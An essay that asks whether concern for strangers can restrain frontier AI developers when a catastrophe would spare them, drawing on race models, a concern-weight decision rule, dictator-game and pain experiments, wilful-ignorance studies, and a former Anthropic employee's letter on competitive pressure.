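# Can concern for others restrain AI developers when a catastrophe would spare them?

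## Why developers' own safety may not protect everyone else

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the people with influence inside those companies. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they keep building it. A common argument for optimism is that developers will build AI carefully because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too.

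Shared fate means that the people who cause a catastrophe suffer it along with everyone else. It is an attractive reason for optimism because it relies only on developers wanting to stay alive, not on their being good.

Many of the harms AI could cause would never reach the people who build it. An attack on a distant country, mass unemployment or AI-run repression would fall mostly on outsiders, meaning people who don't work for the developer, invest in it or trade with it. A developer's wish to live doesn't protect outsiders from these harms. Apart from the law, only some form of concern for other people could hold the developer back, and whether that concern is strong enough is largely an empirical question.

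### The argument from shared fate

Rohin Shah gave one of the clearest statements of the argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019. He was then a PhD student at Berkeley and now leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. His very rough guess was that there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more. This was partly because he expected the institutions building AI to be careful. When the interviewers asked whether competition might lead those institutions to continue despite safety failures, Shah rejected the usual comparison with nuclear weapons. He argued that nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hurt the other side and not oneself, whereas with AI, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too."

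Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI catastrophe would kill the developers along with everyone else.
2. The developers know this.
3. They want to live more than they want whatever haste would bring them.
4. So they will take care.

At a press event that Fortune (2023) covered, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

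There is good evidence that leading AI developers know about the danger. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reviews the public record. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the worst case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on extinction risk in May 2023. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of the risk above 10 percent within a decade. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making an AI far more capable than humans pursue the goals its makers intend.

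It is less certain that wanting to live would make developers careful. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, points out that developers choose between profit and some chance of death, perhaps a distant one, rather than certain death. Grace imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet built. This person cares a great deal about humanity's future but thinks there is only a 1% chance that this particular model is the dangerous one, and cancelling the project would badly damage their career. Deploying can look like the better choice, especially if somebody else would deploy a similar model anyway, because cancelling would then do even less to reduce the risk.

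*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy. In a simplified version, V is the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, S the loser's payoff, p the chance of a catastrophe and D the damage it would do to each player. A developer who deploys first can expect V − I − pD. A developer who waits while the rival deploys can expect S − pD, since a catastrophe caused by the rival would kill both. The difference is V − I − S, which doesn't depend on the chance of a catastrophe or the damage it would do. The developer therefore deploys whenever V − I is greater than S, even if V − I is smaller than pD and even the winner should expect a loss. Tan calls those cases the "suicide region", and a larger D makes the region wider.

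The result assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless and that the winner takes nearly everything. Shah doubted the second assumption in 2019, expecting power to shift gradually, with no moment at which anyone could declare victory. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players decide before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. So the knowledge that a catastrophe would harm them too may restrain developers who believe their rivals' choices are still open, but do very little to restrain those who believe they are already in a race.

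Developers may also acknowledge a danger without feeling that they are at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they note that inventors have often died of, or sickened from, their own inventions. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of these researchers acknowledge the danger without really expecting it to happen to them. If so, the premise that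 developers know the danger is weaker than the public record suggests.

Shared fate can still restrain developers. A danger that looks large, close and plainly of one's own making will frighten most people, and frightened people slow down. But these objections all accept the argument's first premise, that the developer would die too, and that premise is the bigger weakness.

### Harms that would spare the developer

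In the 2019 interview, Shah limited his argument to AI systems that pursue goals other than ours, and the outcome under discussion was extinction. His argument that developers will try not to kill everyone does not show that they will be careful in general.

Suppose a militia uses a widely available model to shut down the power and water of a country where the developer has no offices and few paying users. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and on how they test them. Safeguards take money and time, and the people who would die without them live far from the developer. A biological weapon is a less clear example because an epidemic, unlike a blackout, can spread to San Francisco. The developer may even have made money from the model the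 militia used. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same release serves both good and malicious uses, and that the firm captures the gains while its price leaves out the catastrophic risk.

Mass job loss could even benefit the developer, whose revenue would tend to rise with the losses because it would be selling the replacement for the workers. Losses on the scale some chief executives predict are far from certain. LeCun expects AI to resemble earlier technological revolutions, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 had fallen to 6.4% in March from 9.2% the previous September. The same article cited Anthropic research which found that its AI could in theory already do the tasks of many jobs in law, finance and management. Häggström says that even an AI transition that killed nobody would probably wreak havoc on labour markets,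 and that nobody has asked the public for its consent.

Developers profit most directly from harm in the case of repression, because a government that uses AI to watch its citizens and pick out dissidents is a paying customer. AI companies might also abuse their own position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after governments and warned that they could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". A month later, Amodei told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in a few firms (Fortune, 2026). Fear of death cannot explain that discomfort, since the power is partly Amodei's own, but expressing it required little of him, so it is weak evidence that he would act on it.

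### What could take the place of fear

In all three cases, the developer lacks a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on its own survival or income. Such a reason is an other-regarding motive, and it can rest on other people's welfare, on a duty to them or on their opinion. These motives work differently from law and from one another.

Law and liability give a developer a reason to prevent harm to others, whether or not it cares about them. Mandatory standards threaten it with a penalty before any harm occurs, and liability makes it compensate victims afterwards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that other safety-critical industries rely on both, along with enforcement and a public expectation that risks will stay low.

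General altruism works without any outside party. The decision-maker treats a stranger's loss as bad in itself, and nobody else can check how much weight they give it. The weight at which a profitable project stops looking worthwhile can be calculated, and it varies enormously with the size of the profit and the harm.

A mission commitment is a company's public promise, in a charter, a legal form or a safety policy, to put some public good above profit. The company usually writes the commitment itself and judges whether it has kept its promise. Legal form is a partial exception. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

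Professional duties come with a person's occupation, as a doctor's do. Colleagues enforce them by giving or withholding respect, by excluding people who violate them, and sometimes through a licensing board, though AI researchers don't need a licence.

Love of family differs from altruism. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* shows how far the two can diverge with the example of Zell Kravinsky, a philanthropist who has said he would not let many children die so that his own could live. Most parents feel the opposite. A parent's love protects a stranger's child only when the same harm threatens the parent's own, so family ties extend shared fate to a few more people and perhaps to another generation.

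Reputational damage, like liability, is a penalty imposed from outside, but no court sets its size. That depends on who is watching and what they can withhold. Customers, investors, suppliers and recruits deal with a company by choice and can stop, but villagers in a blacked-out country have no such dealings to end. Employees are somewhere in between, since they can take up the outsiders' complaint by signing open letters or resigning.

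If liability worked perfectly, much of this would matter less. One clear advantage it has over shared fate is that claimants and courts still exist after a catastrophe that most people survive. But *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes nuclear-style rules for AI, notes that the liable party's solvency usually caps liability in practice. A worker who loses a job to cheaper software ordinarily has no claim against the firm that sold it, and a dissident can hardly sue under the laws of the government doing the repressing. In those cases, restraint would have to come mostly from concern for others.

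### When restraint counts as evidence

Developers do hold back sometimes, and when they do they tend to describe it as concern for the world. To find out whether concern for others had anything to do with it, one has to rule out the duller explanations. Restraint is evidence of an other-regarding motive only if three things are true of it:

- the harm would have fallen on outsiders;
- holding back cost the developer money, speed or market position;
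- no law or contract compelled it.

If the developer was also in danger, self-preservation would explain why it held back. If holding back required no sacrifice, almost any motive would explain it. And if a regulator or a contract demanded restraint, obedience would be enough to explain it.

Developers talk most about the risk of human extinction, but their caution about it reveals little about their regard for strangers, because extinction would kill the developers too. Suppose one chief executive cares about everyone and another cares about nobody else. If each delays the next model after learning that it might kill every human being, we can't tell them apart from outside. The delay is evidence of concern for others only to the extent that the caring executive is more likely to delay than the selfish one, and here the two are about equally likely to do so. The caring one may be a little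 more likely. If Grace and Tan are right that a selfish developer would often gamble, then a developer who refuses even a small risk of extinction is showing something beyond self-interest. But to measure how much, we would need to know what risk of death that person would accept for the rewards of releasing the model.

Anthropic's most recent delay is real restraint, but it is only weak evidence of concern for people whom a catastrophe would single out. In late November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news the same day, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment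 and the security around its weights, the files that make up the trained model, and no incident had prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay was a sacrifice, and by his account the company chose it freely. But it doesn't clearly meet the condition about outsiders, because Anthropic also had its own reasons to delay. A badly aligned superintelligence would threaten Amodei as much as anyone. Better security might protect strangers, since thieves who stole the weights might well use them against other people, but it also protects the company's most valuable property.

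Google DeepMind's long-standing team on the safety of advanced AI is a similar case. Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the company never needed to have the team or spend the money, and that "they definitely do care". He still advises outside researchers to treat the companies as apathetic, because a new safety measure has to compete with many other demands on the same model. DeepMind's voluntary spending is not trivial, but it is mainly meant to prevent a loss of control over AI that would also endanger the company's own staff.

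What a company gives up by being careful can also be hard to measure. Amodei's essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented recruits, who tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies then copy the practices. If that is right, a careful company recovers some of what it gives up by hiring better staff, and any such return it could have expected should be subtracted from its sacrifice. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Those are the right kind of episodes to examine, and for each one we should ask who would have been hurt otherwise.

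The conditions are strict, and a developer who fails them may still care a great deal about strangers. A developer whose caution protects everyone, themselves included, could be acting for everyone's sake or only for their own, and the caution would look the same. A less dramatic decision would be better evidence of concern for others, such as a company turning down a lucrative surveillance contract with a foreign government when no law forbids the sale and no customer would leave over it.

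## How much concern for strangers it takes to stop a profitable project

A company that turns down a surveillance contract gives up a known sum of money to avoid harming strangers. How much its managers would have to care about those strangers to turn it down depends on the sum, the size of the harm and any good they think the project would do. A short formula shows how these trade off, and experiments give some idea of how much people care about strangers.

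### The decision rule

Let G be the developer's private gain from going ahead, in dollars, and B the expected benefit to everyone else. Let p be the probability that the project does serious harm and H the total harm if it does, so the expected harm is pH. The developer would bear a share s of the harm, and other people would bear the rest, 1 − s. The concern weight, a, is how much the decision-maker counts a stranger's loss relative to an equal loss of their own, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally).

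The developer counts its own gains and losses in full and multiplies everyone else's by a. It therefore goes ahead if

G + aB > pH[s + a(1 − s)]

When all the victims are outsiders, s is zero and the right-hand side shrinks to apH. Rearranging, concern stops the project only if

a > G / (pH − B)

This assumes that pH is larger than B. If it isn't, the developer believes the project will do other people at least as much good as harm, so no amount of concern for them will stop the project.

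Suppose a project would earn the developer $10 billion and carries a 10% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to outsiders, so that G is $10 billion and pH is $100 billion. If the project benefits nobody else, the threshold for a is 10/100, or 0.1, so a developer who values a stranger's dollar at more than ten cents of their own will stop. If the developer expects $60 billion of benefits to others, the threshold rises to 10/40, or 0.25. At $95 billion, it rises to 10/5, or 2. Even a developer who cares about strangers exactly as much as about themselves (a = 1) would then go ahead, because the total benefit of $105 billion exceeds the expected harm.

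| Expected benefit to others (B) | Threshold for a if pH = $100 billion | Threshold for a if pH = $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| $60 billion | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| $80 billion | 0.50 | nothing stops it |
| $95 billion | nothing stops it | nothing stops it |

The right-hand column shows the same project as judged by a developer who thinks the expected harm is 30% smaller. With $60 billion of expected benefits, this raises the threshold from 0.25 to 1, from ordinary decency to something close to sainthood. Beliefs about benefit and harm therefore matter as much as kindness, and a kind developer with optimistic estimates will build the same thing as a callous one. The developer usually makes these estimates itself, and nobody has good data on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened or on how many diseases a future model will cure.

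This problem affects fear less. A developer who cares about nobody else stops when its own share of the expected harm, pHs, is larger than G, which in the example means an s above 0.1. B doesn't appear in that comparison, so optimism about what AI will do for humanity, which can cancel out concern for strangers, gives a selfish developer no reason to accept a danger to itself.

The rule also allows large enough benefits to outweigh any harm, including deaths. Someone who thinks it wrong to profit from killing strangers, however many other people benefit, would refuse without weighing the benefits against the deaths.

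### What people give up for one stranger

Economists usually measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of these experiments, dictators gave away about 28% on average, and 36% of them gave nothing. Converting a gift into a concern weight requires an assumption about how quickly money loses its value as a person gets more of it. If every doubling of the money is worth the same to its owner, someone who gives away 28% is acting as though their concern weight, a, were about 0.4. That would be enough to stop the project in the example at a B of $60 billion, but the concern weight of the 36% who gave nothing seems close to zero.

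These gifts also depend on what else the dictator could have done. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and found his results robust with one important exception. Dictators gave significantly less if they could also take money from the other player. A fixed concern for the stranger wouldn't produce that pattern, since a gift is worth the same to the stranger either way. Some people apparently give because keeping everything is the meanest choice available, and they stop giving when they could take money instead.

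A simpler version of the game measures concern more directly. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let dictators choose between $6 for themselves and $1 for the other player, or $5 each. The fair option costs the dictator $1 and gives the other player $4 more, so by the decision rule anyone with a concern weight above 0.25 should take it, and 74% did. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the game with sealed envelopes so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what, and 78% took the fair option. Some of these people may have just liked an even split, but about three quarters appear to have had a concern weight above 0.25.

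People show still more concern when the harm is physical pain. The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) with 80 pairs of adults who never learned who their partners were. One member of each pair, the decider, sat alone and made about 150 choices between options that combined money with electric shocks, such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to the partner in half of the choices and to the decider in the other half. The experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end. On average, deciders wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. They gave up 20p to prevent each shock to themselves and 40p to prevent each shock to the stranger.

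Taken literally, those prices imply that *a* is between 1.7 and 2, above the top of the scale. But the same volunteers gave only 20% of their winnings to charity when offered the chance. The prices were also low, since 50p was enough for volunteers to accept a stranger receiving another mildly painful shock.

This may be because people particularly dislike making money from someone else's pain. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, participants divided shocks between themselves and another person, and only 15 of 47 kept more than half of the shocks. By contrast, more than half of participants put the stranger first when they had to trade pain against money. Closeness matters too. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose between pain for themselves and pain for people at various social distances. They let the pain go to the person closest to them 40% of the time, to the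 fifth closest 50% of the time, and to the forty-fifth closest 57% of the time, though even that person is much closer than villagers on another continent.

People are more selfish when the sacrifice is pain rather than money. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, confirmed with 63 participants that people turn down money to spare a stranger from shocks. But the participants were much less willing to take shocks themselves so that the stranger could have the money, and those who were generous in one situation were not reliably generous in the other.

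*Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (Zhang, Ni and Li, 2025) is more relevant to AI developers. In its first study, 80 people made the usual trade-offs between money and shocks, but in half of the choices the money reduced a loss instead of adding to a gain. People showed extra concern for the stranger when they stood to gain money, but not when they stood to lose it. In a second study, the hormone oxytocin brought that concern back, apparently because people who took it were more likely to see the task as one of harming others. A company with a comfortable lead might think of caution as forgoing some profit, while one in a close race is more likely to think of it as losing a position it already holds. If these results carry over, managers in a close race will care less about who gets hurt.

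### When there are many victims

In the decision rule, ten times as many victims count for ten times as much. Most people's concern doesn't seem to work that way.

Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2016), in *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off*, describe an experiment in which a decider chose how many units of a good to provide. In one of the games, each unit earned a point for the decider and a point for a poorer player, the receiver, and took a point from every member of a group of payers. The group had 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 members. Here G and B are both 1 and the harm is the number of payers, so the threshold for a falls quickly as the group grows:

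- 4 payers: 1/3, or 0.33
- 8 payers: 1/7, or 0.14
- 16 payers: 1/15, or 0.07
- 32 payers: 1/31, or 0.03

If each person had a fixed concern weight, more of them should have refused to provide the good as the number of payers grew. Across the experiment's games, deciders provided less with four payers than with one, but adding payers beyond four made no further difference on average. With 32 payers, the average decider in this game still provided 5.6 units, which gave the decider and the receiver a combined 11.2 points and took a total of 179.2 points from the payers.

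Selfishness explains only part of this. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that about 65% of people took everyone's welfare into account but ignored the size of an affected group in at least one kind of game. About a quarter of those who shared most generously with a single poor person also took the maximum from the people paying when the costs were large and spread across many of them. *One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the paper, reports that the pattern held whether or not the person deciding profited.

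Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain these choices. *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier round with 383 Munich students and up to 40 payers, in which the screen showed the group's total payoff next to each choice, so the students could see how much they were destroying. The researchers fitted the behaviour with a model in which the weight a decider puts on the payers grows with their number but levels off at a ceiling.

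A ceiling on concern would be disastrous at the scale of AI. If the $100 billion of expected harm in the example consisted of a million people losing $100,000 each, a developer who cared fully about the first four victims and not at all about the rest would count only $400,000 of harm against a gain of $10 billion. This example is exaggerated, and a manager who calculated the total harm would weigh it better. Still, the gain grows with every customer, while concern may hardly grow with the number of victims.

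People also judge a number of deaths against the size of the population it comes from. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) explain in *Sympathy and callousness* that ten deaths cause great concern in a community of 200 but seem insignificant in a population of many millions. If a developer's product reaches a billion people, nearly any group of victims is a tiny fraction of its users.

The evidence has weakened for psychologists' frequent claim that a single named victim moves people more than a statistic does. That claim would suggest showing developers the faces of those they might hurt. Small and her co-authors had found that teaching people about the discrepancy made them give less to the named victim and no more to the statistical ones. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the work and found no difference between named and statistical victims to begin with, according to FORRT's *Sympathy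 and callousness*; the estimated effect was zero to three decimal places. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, reran another classic experiment with 2,003 Americans. They too found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*. People's insensitivity to numbers is a better-supported reason for pessimism than the fact that the victims are unidentified.

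### Choosing not to know

Participants in all of these experiments were told what their choices would do to others. Developers often have to find this out, and they can decide how hard to look.

Dana and colleagues tested what dictators do when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the other player. Dictators still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they could not see the other player's payoffs. A coin flip had determined whether the $6 option gave the other player $1, as before, or $5, which made it better for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44% never did. When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% chose fairly, compared with 74% of the dictators who had known the payoffs from the start.

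The decision rule helps explain why ignorance is such a good excuse. For someone who hasn't looked, the $6 option is equally likely to cost the other player $4 or gain them $4. The expected harm and benefit cancel out, so no concern weight, however high, gives a reason to refuse the extra dollar. A perfectly kind person who couldn't find out the other player's payoff could take the $6 with a clear conscience, but a kind person who could find out by pressing the button would press it.

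Larson and Capra suspected that dictators had more ordinary reasons for not clicking. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to feel less responsible for things they fail to do. So they had dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other player's payoffs. Opening either folder took the same time and effort. Just over half still picked the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of those dictators took the $6. Fair choices under conflict fell from 78% to 22%. The experiment was small, with 54 students, only some of whom were dictators. One of the players on the receiving end guessed that dictators wanted "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person."

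Later work confirms the effect but finds it smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone got the information, less than half the drop in the original experiment. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies with available figures. It also cites null results in Norwegian samples and in some donation experiments, and suggests that inattention, rather than the search for an excuse, may account for a sizable part of the ignorance.

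How often people avoid information depends heavily on circumstances, and several that Grossman and Hua list are familiar from AI development. People avoid it more when they are short of time, when finding out costs more, and when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone. They avoid it most when ignorance is the default. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to look, and fewer still when they were shown the information unless they declined it.

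A developer about to release a model is in a hurry, thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and has to pay for every study it commissions. It can stay ignorant of harms without suppressing any evidence. If it never asks how a police force abroad might use the model, it won't count the resulting harms, and the benefits will seem to outweigh them. Making tests for such harms routine, so that skipping one requires a decision, would be easier than trying to make people kinder.

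### From laboratory games to billion-dollar decisions

In principle, small stakes should be enough to measure a, because it is a ratio. Someone who gives up $1 so that a stranger can have $4 should also give up $10 billion to spare strangers a loss of $40 billion. But the values measured in the experiments range from about 0.03 or less, for 32 payers, to nearly 2, for electric shocks. People don't apply the same concern weight to every decision, so the developer's situation should be compared with the laboratory situation that most resembles it.

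People cared most in Crockett's experiment, where the decider's own choice would certainly cause a specific person pain and the decider would visibly profit from it. AI harms to outsiders, by contrast, are uncertain, fall on large numbers of people, and usually come through someone else, such as a militia or an employer. They are much more like the games with many payers and hidden payoffs, where concern for others had the least effect.

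The prospect of money can also lead people to let a stranger be hurt. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20, of which they could spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to weaken or cancel a shock to someone they had just met. They were told that a computer would multiply the money they had left at the end by up to ten, for a possible £200. They watched what they believed was live video of the other person's hand reacting to the shocks, though it was a recording. All of them kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. If people will do this for a chance at £200 while watching the victim's hand, they should be at least as willing to do it for $10 billion when they can't see the victim.

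A developer may show more restraint than a student in a laboratory. A founder who already has several billion dollars may have little use for another, so their personal G could be far smaller than the company's. Companies also deliberate for months, with staff whose job is to work out the consequences, and in Crockett's experiment the most altruistic people took longest to decide for others. But founders may want victory or influence more than money. A chief executive who gives up profit is also giving up other people's, and may feel a duty to investors not to.

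Participants are typically students or volunteers deciding alone, whereas developers make release decisions in committees and under market competition, which can change how people behave. No one has run the experiment on frontier developers with billions of dollars at stake, so the nearest evidence comes from companies in other industries, such as DuPont, which chose to keep using a toxic chemical that was reaching its neighbours' drinking water. The laboratory figures for a single stranger probably overstate the concern a developer would act on, and by a wide margin when the victims are numerous and unfamiliar.

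Asking developers what they would do is unlikely to settle the question. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked another 26 people to imagine facing the £20 choice. On average, these people said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything. The researchers also described the experiment to 88 others and asked whether people would do more or less harm when the shocks and money were real; 74% predicted less harm. An executive who sincerely promises to abandon a harmful but lucrative project is making the same kind of prediction.

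## How altruism can become a reason to build faster

A developer who cares about strangers may still harm them by being too optimistic about its project. Caring more about them can also push the developer in the wrong direction, by giving it a reason to build faster once it compares its project with what a rival would do in its place.

### From concern to a duty to stay ahead

The reasoning has five steps:

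1. The developer cares about what happens to the world.
2. Advanced AI could help the world enormously.
3. Other companies will build it whatever the developer does, and they are less careful.
4. The developer can make AI go better only from a position among the leaders.
5. So the developer has a duty to stay ahead.

Amodei has described taking the early steps himself. He trained as a biologist and hoped to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else could, and by 2016 he was also working on its risks. He argues that when many actors can build AI, how they build it matters enormously, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

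The third step is the replacement argument, the claim that holding back is pointless because someone less careful would do the same thing. It changes the decision rule from the previous section. Assume again that all the victims are outsiders, so that going ahead does them an expected harm of pH. If the developer stops, there is some chance, r, that a rival fills the gap, and the rival's version does serious harm with probability q. Stopping then has an expected harm of its own, rqH. The developer goes ahead if

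G + aB* > a(pH − rqH)

where B* is the benefit to other people that no rival would have provided.

In the earlier example G was $10 billion and pH was $100 billion. Suppose a rival is certain to step in if the developer stops, and has a 15% chance of doing the same $1 trillion of harm. Stopping then has an expected harm of $150 billion, so going ahead reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $50 billion, and the more the developer cares about them, the stronger its reason to build. If the rival is only 50% likely to step in, the expected harm of stopping falls to $75 billion. Going ahead then adds $25 billion of expected harm, and if B* is zero, any developer with a concern weight above 0.4 should stop. Going ahead adds harm when r, the probability that the rival steps in, is below two thirds, and reduces harm when r is above it. Whether an altruistic developer should build can therefore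 depend on its guess about its competitors, and few companies judge their competitors impartially.

A developer who uses the replacement argument to treat the harms of AI as inevitable must, to be consistent, apply it to the benefits too. If a rival would certainly build much the same model, it would also deliver much the same cures, and B* is close to zero.

The move from the fourth step to the fifth is doubtful too. A company can study frontier models and advise governments about them from a close second place. The calculation above also treats the rival's carelessness as fixed, but the leader may make rivals hurry by staying ahead, which would raise q.

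### A former employee's account

Shaya Zarkesh believes that something like this happened at Anthropic. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) in late November.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people developing the most powerful AI understood its risks and were willing to take costly action to avoid them. He also thinks the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that the founders' belief makes it easier to justify compromising on safety, because if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead. He gradually became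 disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

He says this helps explain how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as desirable. He also names two safety policies that Anthropic abandoned under competitive pressure. It removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store a business customer's exchanges with the model. The second may matter more for outsiders, since a company that keeps no record of a conversation will presumably find it harder to notice that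 someone used the model to plan an attack.

Zarkesh finds it hard to justify Anthropic's overall effect on the world. He believes the company sped up the race by pushing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. He worries more that its dogmatic and hawkish views of its competitors and of China have held back cooperation.

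Zarkesh connects the two complaints. Much of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That gives the company an incentive to keep distrusting the others, especially OpenAI and Altman, because a more charitable view of them would make its own acceleration harder to defend. Individuals have the same incentive, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh includes himself among them. As competitors came to share many of Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that work he was proud of had made the world worse. He writes that he did not realize how much motivated reasoning he had done until he left. He also calls his earlier attitude to Altman "far too cynical," in a passage quoted in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher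 Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

Zarkesh's letter also praises Anthropic for its precedents on safety and transparency, its published alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and its efforts to make people aware of the risks. He considers three of its recent decisions meaningful sacrifices: embedding outside evaluators, delaying a major training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

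His practical concern is how AI companies can slow down together. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh regards their publication as an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He accepts that OpenAI may favour an agreement based on these figures for competitive reasons, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But there will be reasonable objections to almost any agreement, and Anthropic may struggle to tell whether it is rejecting one because the terms are flawed or because it would lose its lead. Amodei's November essay mentioned OpenAI's disclosure in one sentence, which Zarkesh found dismissive. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter,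 he hopes Amodei and Altman will spend more time talking and see each other as more than the heads of competing institutions.

This account comes from one former employee, and bias may not explain the changes in strategy. A company that set out to stay near the frontier might also change course because its rivals advanced faster than it expected. Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic kept its low opinion of its rivals even as they moved closer to its own views on risk is stronger evidence of bias. He also admits to sharing the bias, which people seldom do to flatter themselves. But he gave up a job at Anthropic, so he has his own reasons to conclude that leaving was right, and IT之家 reports that his conversations since then have made him surer of it.

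Ben Thompson, an outsider who analyses the technology business and is not mainly concerned with catastrophes, had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argued in June that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government.

### The case for taking part

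If careful people all stayed away from frontier companies, the companies would still exist, and the people left in them would care less on average. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led a team studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic partly for this kind of reason. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he wanted to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and thought that working there might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well.

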